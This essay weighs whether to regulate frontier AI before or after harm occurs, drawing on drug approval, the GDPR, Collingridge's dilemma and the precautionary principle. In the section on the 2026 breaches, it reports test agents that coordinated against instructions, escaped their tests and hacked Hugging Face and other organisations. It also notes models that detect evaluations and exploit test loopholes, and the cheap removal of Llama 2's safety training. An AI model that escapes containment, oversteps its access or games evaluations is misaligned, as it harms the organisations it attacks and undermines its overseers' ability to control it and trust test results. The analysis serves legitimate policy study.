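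About a third of existing apps also left the store. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps would reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 per cent in the long run. The estimate does not include the value of better privacy.

The figure for departing apps is weak evidence, because Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps in 2018. Over 116,000 disappeared on one day in late March, two months before the law took effect, and the number of apps in Apple's store did not fall that spring. The fall in new apps is better evidence, since it was about as large in Apple's store. But the GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, so the economists had no unaffected group for comparison. New apps had also begun to decline before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers who saw the law coming,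 though a maturing market would produce a similar decline. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven reported deciding not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had left the business.

This evidence applies better to the many small firms that build products on AI models than to the few companies that train frontier models, because it comes from app stores that each received around 200,000 new apps a quarter before the decline. A rule that covered only frontier developers would leave small firms free to experiment with existing models, but it could delay the better models that some of their products need.

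### What trial and error teaches

Thierer, following the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, argues that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act can never do anything. Engineers improve their designs by learning from failures they did not predict, but governments often leave old rules unchanged. The Technology Liberation Front essay cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated.

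Much of this holds for AI, where users keep finding abilities and faults that developers missed. But experiments can be small, and the list Thierer quotes from the writer Kevin Kelly of ways people evaluate technologies in action begins with laboratory tests, prototypes and pilot programmes. A cautious rule could require those steps before a wider release.

Engineers have also turned lessons from failures into requirements for later projects. In 1940 the wind tore apart the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, and wind-tunnel tests then became standard for long suspension bridges. Anyone could study the collapse because it happened in public and was filmed. Outsiders learn much less from an AI company's mistakes when the company publishes only some of them.

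### The price of asking permission

The best-known study of prior approval is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper on new medicines in the United States. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. That year, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress reversed the default by requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

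Peltzman used data from before 1962 to relate the number of new drugs each year to the size of the market. He then estimated that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962 under the old rules. The actual average for 1963 to 1970 was about 16. He also found that few of the earlier drugs had been ineffective, so the new test of effectiveness saved patients little. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a tax of about 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

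Critics answered that the number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, and had fallen in other countries too. Counting drugs also gives a near-copy of an existing medicine the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but well short of the whole decline.

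Requiring approval can also protect established companies, because a fixed cost is a larger burden for a small firm. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the GDPR took effect, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the suppliers' market became about 17 per cent more concentrated. The drop in the number of suppliers used was temporary.

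Legislators can limit this problem by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its threshold of 10^26 operations. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will start to apply to smaller companies, so legislators would have to keep raising it or find a better measure of danger.

### What delay costs

Econlib (2007), an economics website, praises More for treating the progress that a restriction prevents as a loss just as real as visible damage. Officials have a reason to overlook this loss, because newspapers report the deaths from a bad drug they approved but seldom the deaths caused by delaying a good one.

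In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that American patients were dying because the FDA was slow to approve beta blockers, a class of heart drugs already on sale in Europe. He estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. Wardell was still right about the class, because other beta blockers proved safer and saved lives after heart attacks.

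Estimates of how much income AI regulation costs are much less reliable. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster adoption of AI. The government would gain that revenue only if state laws slow adoption and faster adoption makes the economy more productive, and CCIA made its own assumptions about both. If state laws slow adoption only half as much as CCIA assumes, and tax revenue changes in proportion, the total falls to about $320 billion.

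The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's estimate concerns the federal budget and compares state laws with a single national rulebook, so it cannot show what requiring prior approval for frontier models would cost the public.

How much people lose from a delay would depend on what they could use in the meantime. A patient with no other treatment loses a great deal when regulators delay a drug. When regulators delay a frontier model, its customers can still use the previous one, so they lose only the improvement during the delay. That loss could still be large if the new model would have found a cure that the old one could not.

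### Objections from history

Supporters of the doctrine often argue from inventions that turned out well. *The Proactionary Principle* lists electricity, X-rays and chlorinated water among the things that widespread precaution would have prevented. People remember successes like these better than technologies that failed, so the list is biased.

X-rays also harmed people at first. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, lost both arms to radiation damage and died in 1904, and shoe shops were still X-raying children's feet in the 1950s. A supporter can reply that inventions that never got permission are also missing from the record, so it is biased in both directions, and that X-rays have saved far more people than they hurt. That is true, but hospitals could have used X-rays even if shoe shops had not been allowed to.

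The commercial internet is the favourite modern example, because in 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead its development. The US government had already paid for the research network from which the internet grew and, until 1995, for its main American backbone. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Thierer recommends letting companies innovate without prior approval and relying on lawsuits to deal with harm afterwards. Internet companies were shielded from many of those lawsuits, so their success is poor evidence for that combination.

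His supporters can answer that the government funded the network without deciding how people would use it. They can add that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at a publicly funded laboratory in Europe, yet Europe has produced far fewer large internet companies than the United States. But Europe also had less venture capital and many languages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its rules.

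A further objection is that acting early can benefit some people and harm others. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) uses the example of fossil fuel companies, which gain by acting early and bear only part of the cost of pollution, while people worried about their water gain by waiting. Similarly, an AI company earns money from an early release, while strangers may suffer the fraud or cyberattacks it makes easier.

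The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. On that evidence, the benefits of developers' work far exceed their profits. But Nordhaus was measuring the gains from innovation in general, and a particular product can harm other people more than it benefits its customers, even if those customers value it highly.

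### Why the fifth premise matters most

The first four premises are reasons to think that *B*, the benefit lost by restricting a safe technology, is larger than it looks. They put no limit on *H*, the harm from permitting a dangerous one. If *H* is 999 times *B*, doubling *B* raises the highest acceptable chance that a technology is dangerous from 0.1 to only about 0.2 per cent.

The fifth premise does limit *H*. If people can notice a harm, stop it and repair most of the damage, they lose little by permitting something that turns out to be dangerous. Some writers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread slowly enough for this. But More gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and Thierer includes irreversible harm among his grounds for strict precaution. Both therefore accept that the case for acting first is weakest when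 the harm cannot be undone.

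## When harm can be corrected afterwards

Waiting for harm before acting works well for many products. Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 smartphone in August 2016, and within days some of the phones caught fire. Samsung stopped sales on 2 September and sent out replacements, but some of those caught fire too, because their batteries had a different fault. In October it stopped making the phone and recalled every one. Software updates then kept the remaining phones from charging, and by January 2017 Samsung had recovered 96 per cent of the roughly 3 million it had sold. The company estimated that the episode would cost more than $5 billion. The phones burned some people and damaged cars and homes, but most of the danger was over within two months, even though Samsung's first fix failed.

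### The conditions

Samsung could learn from the fires because six things were true:

- The harm was bounded. A battery could burn down a house, but it could not kill thousands of people at once.
- It was largely reversible. Samsung could take the phones back and refund its customers.
- People noticed it quickly, because a burning phone is hard to miss.
- Engineers could trace it to its cause. They tested about 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries to find the two faults.
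- The response was faster than the harm. One burning phone did not set others alight in other cities, so fires grew only with the number of phones in use.
- Samsung, which could have prevented the fires, paid for much of the damage.

These conditions follow from what has to happen between an accident and its correction. Someone must notice the harm, find its cause and stop it. If the harm does *d* worth of damage a day, these steps take *N*, *C* and *S* days, and people can later repair *R* worth of the damage, then

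loss = *d* × (*N* + *C* + *S*) − *R*

*N* never ends if nobody notices the harm, *C* never ends if nobody can find the cause, and *S* never ends if nobody can withdraw the product. If a single event can kill millions of people, *d* is so large that even one day is too long.

The formula assumes the damage per day stays the same. Suppose instead that a harm has one victim a day in its first week, and the daily number doubles every week. Stopping it after four weeks leaves 105 victims, and stopping it after eight weeks leaves 1,785. If the harm were steady, doubling the delay would only double the number of victims.

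Whether another accident follows depends on who pays for the damage from the first. A company that pays has a reason to prevent the next one, but it may learn very little if strangers bear the loss.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that correction becomes harder as a technology spreads. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time people know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the crashes and pollution much better, they had built their towns around driving.

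Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and correct. He did not conclude that they should ban technologies they don't understand.

An AI model that runs on its developer's own computers is fairly easy to correct. Samsung needed months to collect its recalled phones, while a developer can replace a model for every customer overnight. Dependence is harder to undo. A bank that has rebuilt its work around an AI system cannot easily do without it, even if the developer could switch it off in a minute.

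### How much evidence to wait for

A related problem is the "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence may arrive too late to act on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that governments can also act too early and entrench rules that do not work. Collingridge worried about technologies that had become too entrenched to change, but an AI system could also cause serious harm before anybody depends on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length a passage in which an earlier edition of the safety report warned that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to limit the harm.

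Tests before release could supply the evidence earlier, but they have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should wait for. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study harms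 that are easy to measure. A good record also proves little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Such ties give some people who ask for more evidence a motive to delay, but their request can still be right.

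Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by forbidding certain uses of a model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks and report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a duty to report serious incidents.

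The two sides have since moved closer together. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which the state's governor requested the same month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report recommends whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm, much as Casper and colleagues do. AI researchers from many countries asked for similar reporting in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

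The California report also counts prediction as evidence. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. But the effects of nuclear weapons are easier to predict than those of AI, because physicists can calculate the force of a bomb from a well-tested theory. Nobody has such a theory of what a larger AI model will do, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature.

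The remaining disagreement is whether governments should ever impose substantive limits before anyone has observed the harm. Process rules help people notice a harm and find its cause sooner, but they help much less when the first accident is already too large to repair.

### How far AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Fraud and most cyberattacks do limited harm, but the harm from an engineered epidemic might keep growing because infections spread by themselves. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Whether harm from AI can be corrected afterwards therefore depends largely on whether AI can give untrained people the skill to make a dangerous virus.

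*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters.

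Access to AI did not significantly change how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent. The models often gave people incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have done anything from slightly hindering people to more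 than doubling their chances.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected this only about 36 per cent of the time.

The trial is still good evidence against alarm about the mid-2025 models. They did very well on written biology tests but helped novices far less than those results had suggested. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to find equipment and materials.

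The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. The newest ones it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in August 2025, and newer models can complete far longer tasks, at least in software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because people will get better at using AI and developers are building specialised tools for biology. The trial also provides no evidence about how much AI helps a trained biologist.

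### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights, the model's internal numbers, cannot get them back the way Samsung could get back its phones. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta could ask websites to take them down, but it could not delete the copies that people had already saved.

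Users can also strip out a published model's safeguards. Later in 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

A developer that keeps its weights private can more easily shut down a model that causes harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. But OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and nobody could withdraw an open model in the same way.

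Harm done with a published model can be corrected in some cases, even though the model cannot be recalled. If criminals use the model to find a flaw in a program, the program's maker can often fix the flaw. Published models can also help defenders. OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face used open models to investigate the breach of its servers. Publication is most dangerous where attackers can act quickly and defenders have no quick remedy, as with a new virus.

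### The breaches of 2026

The best evidence on how people notice and correct AI accidents comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack.

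Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. The agents also got into four accounts on other services and read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

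OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates come from Axios and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get unauthorised internet access; around this time an OpenAI team notices such access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and then resumes testing |
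| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after its agents first reached the internet without permission, and eight days after they first ran code at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own servers before OpenAI got in touch. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

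Other developers soon disclosed breaches too. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software had run on 15 systems. The public learned of the oldest breach about three months after it happened. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios.

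OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their riskier work, and OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly. OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

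People who favour correcting harm afterwards can find much support in this incident. The damage was limited, the main victim defended itself, and OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. Better monitoring could also have given OpenAI time to intervene. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

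But the damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on it. They had gained wide control over parts of Hugging Face's systems, and agents trying to destroy data could have done much more harm with the same access.

Correction also depended heavily on the companies involved. Hugging Face, a technology company, had its own security staff and AI tools. A small hospital without them might not have noticed the intruders. OpenAI had the records that tied the attack to its agents and decided how much of them outsiders could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June.

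METR argues in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data to find the underlying cause. OpenAI's own review found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. If that is right, similar behaviour could reappear in another form, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent it. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal guess, but it explains why the small amount of damage does little to reassure some researchers.

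I would put more weight on the reason for the delay. OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the agents but had not switched them on for these tests, and its staff saw warnings and misjudged them. The slow response was therefore avoidable, which is encouraging, but under non-intervention each developer decides for itself whether to run the monitors.

### When the developer does not pay

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 why liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm when the damage would exceed its assets. He called this the judgment-proof problem.

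Suppose a company owns assets worth $10 billion, and its product has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $500 million a year is worth buying. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

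This has happened with ordinary technology. In 2013 a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The railway had only 25 million Canadian dollars of liability insurance, far less than the cost of the damage, and it filed for bankruptcy about a month later.

Large AI developers could pay for most accidents of the kind seen in 2026, but not for a catastrophe. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A small firm that adapts a downloaded model would run out of money far sooner. Governments can require such firms to carry insurance, but insurers limit what they will pay and have few past losses to base prices on.

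Even a rich company pays nothing if its victims cannot prove that it caused their loss. American civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an AI model makes attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which is the central estimate from the biology trial. Of every 14 successful attacks by people using the model, ten would have succeeded without it, so no victim could prove by statistics alone that the model caused the attack to succeed. The attacker's chat records might prove it, but a developer has no such records when people run its model on their own computers.

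Courts can relax these rules. Many companies sold DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it later developed cancer. The daughters often could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so in 1980 California's supreme court allowed them to claim from the makers in proportion to each company's market share. This worked because doctors could link the cancer to the drug even when nobody could identify the maker. It would not help someone who cannot show that AI contributed to their harm.

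Liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down safety problems, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A developer that follows this advice protects itself but makes accidents harder to notice and trace. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to keep records of risks and let courts compare those records with other companies' records.

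In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states told it to preserve its documents. Those investigations began only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the breach. In late 2026 Congress was still considering whether to require such disclosures, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

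## The precautionary principle and the objections to it

People who want to limit a technology before anyone has observed serious harm usually appeal to the precautionary principle. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, a response to problems such as acid rain and North Sea pollution. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) counts more than 20 definitions of it. These range from versions that forbid very little to versions that would stop almost everything, so objections to one version often don't apply to another.

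### Three statements of the principle

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a stronger version from 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others whom the network convened at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out guidelines for applying the principle in the European Union.

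| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers it | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Danger to health or the environment beyond the level the EU has chosen to accept |
| Evidence required | Some sign of a threat, short of full scientific certainty | Some sign of a threat, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect | A scientific evaluation that finds reasonable grounds for concern but cannot settle the size of the risk |
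| Action called for | Cost-effective measures, within each country's capabilities | "Precautionary measures", after an open look at all alternatives, including no action | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection and open to review |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On whoever proposes the activity | Case by case; on the producer for some products |

The Rio version is weak. It only removes one excuse for delay and leaves governments free to reject a measure that costs too much. The Wingspread version is strong because it covers any harm, does not mention costs and puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. Kaivanto adds a "super-strong" version, which Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, put to the US Senate in 2002. It would stop a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally,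 this demands complete certainty, a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

The European Commission's position is closer to the Rio Declaration. It holds that measures must not aim at zero risk and that doing nothing can be the right response. It also requires officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, although public health should weigh more than economic considerations. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, consumers in most cases still have to demonstrate that a product is dangerous, so most products can go on sale without first being proven safe. The main exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives.

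In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls the weak version a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. He admits that some people still reject it. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

Under pure non-intervention, governments wait for proof that AI is dangerous before they regulate it. The Rio Declaration's weak version of the precautionary principle would rule this out if governments extended it from the environment to AI. They could still decline to regulate because of the cost, but not merely because nobody had proved the danger. The weak version does not specify which precautions to take.

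### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection is to the strong version of the principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulating and doing nothing both create possible risks too, so anyone who applied the rule to every option would have to reject them all. Sunstein concludes that the principle is paralysing, which he considers a different fault from being too cautious.

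The replacement of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, shows how this happens. Kaivanto notes that the substitutes did far less damage to ozone, or none, but that some proved toxic in animal tests. They could also cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk could not have kept CFCs or replaced them.

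According to Sunstein, people think the strong version gives clear advice because they look at only some of the risks. People feel losses more keenly than gains they never receive, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what it might provide. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why plane crashes get more attention than heatwaves. This last habit does not always favour caution, because it could make people neglect a disaster that is hard to picture because it has never happened.

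*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version as a rule about the burden of proof on safety. On this reading, a company must research its product's risks before selling it, as drug companies do, but officials do not have to eliminate every risk in the world. This avoids the paralysis because the rule applies to whoever proposes the activity, not to the regulator. However, this reading is hard to reconcile with the full Wingspread statement, which calls for precaution in "all human endeavors" and includes governments among those who must practise it. It also leaves out the harm caused by wrongly refusing an activity, and the people harmed, such as patients, often have no part in the decision.

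The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a more general answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). In his account, every version of the principle has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle does not also count against it. Efficiency requires society to choose the consistent precaution with the lowest costs and side effects.

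One version of the precautionary principle holds that a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify action. By that standard, a permanent worldwide ban on AI research might itself be ruled out, because it could plausibly leave people without a vaccine that AI would have helped design in time to stop a deadly pandemic. A rule that developers must isolate their agents from the internet during hacking tests would pass easily. It would have addressed the failure behind the Hugging Face breach, and nobody has described how isolating a test could lead to catastrophe.

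Steel's test keeps the principle from paralyzing decisions, but its success depends heavily on what counts as plausible. If any imaginable scenario counts, an opponent can always invent one in which the precaution ends in disaster. The test is most useful for exposing double standards. Someone who dismisses loss of control as speculation cannot consistently oppose a short delay because a rival might use the time to take over the world, unless the evidence for that danger is better.

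### Rawls's conditions for avoiding the worst outcome

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different approach, starting with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B. But people who always followed maximin would never cross a road, so the rule needs limits.

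Gardiner took those limits from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Sunstein examines the argument in *We simply do not know*, part of a later article on uncertainty. Rawls thought the rule most plausible when three conditions hold together:

- People cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
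- The other options could end in results that they can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the feared outcome must be realistic.

Advanced AI meets the condition on probabilities fairly well, because nobody has reliable odds for losing control of it. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis can sometimes work even when the odds are completely unknown. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it whatever the probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Nobody has found similar limits for AI, where the possible losses range from nothing to human extinction.

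The condition on gains is the weakest. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that Gardiner's rule is trivial if it applies only where caution means giving up almost nothing. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, nevertheless defends maximin for AI, arguing that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That argument leaves out what people would give up. A permanent ban fails Rawls's condition because they would give up a great deal. A delay of a few months to test one model comes much closer to meeting it, because customers can keep using the previous model.

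Extinction is clearly an outcome people can hardly accept, and this part of the case for caution does not depend on how likely extinction is. Whether extinction is a realistic prospect is more contentious. The breaches of 2026 made loss of control more credible by showing that AI agents can escape a test and attack real companies, but they did not show that agents could defeat all of humanity's attempts to stop them. Sunstein also warns that earlier writers applied the same reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly dated.

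Maximin also applies only when the cautious option's worst outcome is tolerable. Gardiner's rule is therefore a stronger case for tests and short delays than for abandoning AI.

### Peterson's argument from rational choice

Sunstein's objection is that the principle gives no advice. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that even a version with clear advice would conflict with basic requirements of rational choice. He considered a rule for acts that may have fatal outcomes: if two fatal outcomes are equally bad, prefer the act that is less likely to produce one. He then set out three further conditions:

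- Total order: people can rank any two acts, and their rankings do not run in circles.
- Dominance: people do not prefer one act to another that turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world.
- Archimedes: if a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely relative to a worse one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

Peterson proved that no set of preferences can satisfy the rule and all three conditions. The conflict comes mostly from the Archimedes condition. Suppose a research project has a 90 per cent chance of curing a disease and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. A modified project has only an 80 per cent chance of finding the cure. The Archimedes condition implies that some lower chance of killing everyone, perhaps one in two million, would make the modified project exactly as good as the original. But the precautionary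 rule implies that the modified project is strictly better, because it is less likely to kill everyone, so the rule and the condition contradict each other.

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem challenged three of Peterson's premises. He argued that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty was not general enough and that his rule did not properly capture the precautionary principle. He also rejected the Archimedes condition, because some people hold that no ordinary benefit can compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe. Peterson replied that his argument still stood.

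Kaivanto argues that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle rest on "protected values", which people refuse to trade against anything else, and that this refusal violates the continuity axiom, a close relative of the Archimedes condition. The weak version does not violate the axiom because it treats all losses as finite and comparable. Peterson's proof therefore does little to undermine the Rio version.

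Defenders of the strong version can reject the Archimedes condition, but this commits them to extreme choices. If no benefit can justify even a tiny extra chance of a pandemic, a government could never approve a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, however many lives its vaccines might save. Many philosophers would therefore ignore risks below some minimum probability. Kaivanto thinks a fixed minimum is a mistake, because the minimum should depend on the stakes and the quality of the evidence.

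### Repeated exposure to ruin

The strongest reason to refuse such trades comes from risks that people take repeatedly. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors, makes this argument and reserves the principle for ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. Ordinary losses average out over time because later gains can offset them, but ruin leaves no chance to recover.

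Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles her money nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves her with nothing. Each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.8. After 20 bets, her expected wealth is about 127,000 times what she started with, but the chance that she has any money left is only 12 per cent. The average is so high because she becomes enormously rich in the few cases where she wins every bet. Humanity has only one history, so a high average over many possible worlds is of little use if the real one ends.

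If each trial carries a chance of ruin *r*, the chance of surviving *n* trials is

survival = (1 − *r*)^*n*

| Chance of ruin in each trial | Survival after 10 trials | After 100 trials | After 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

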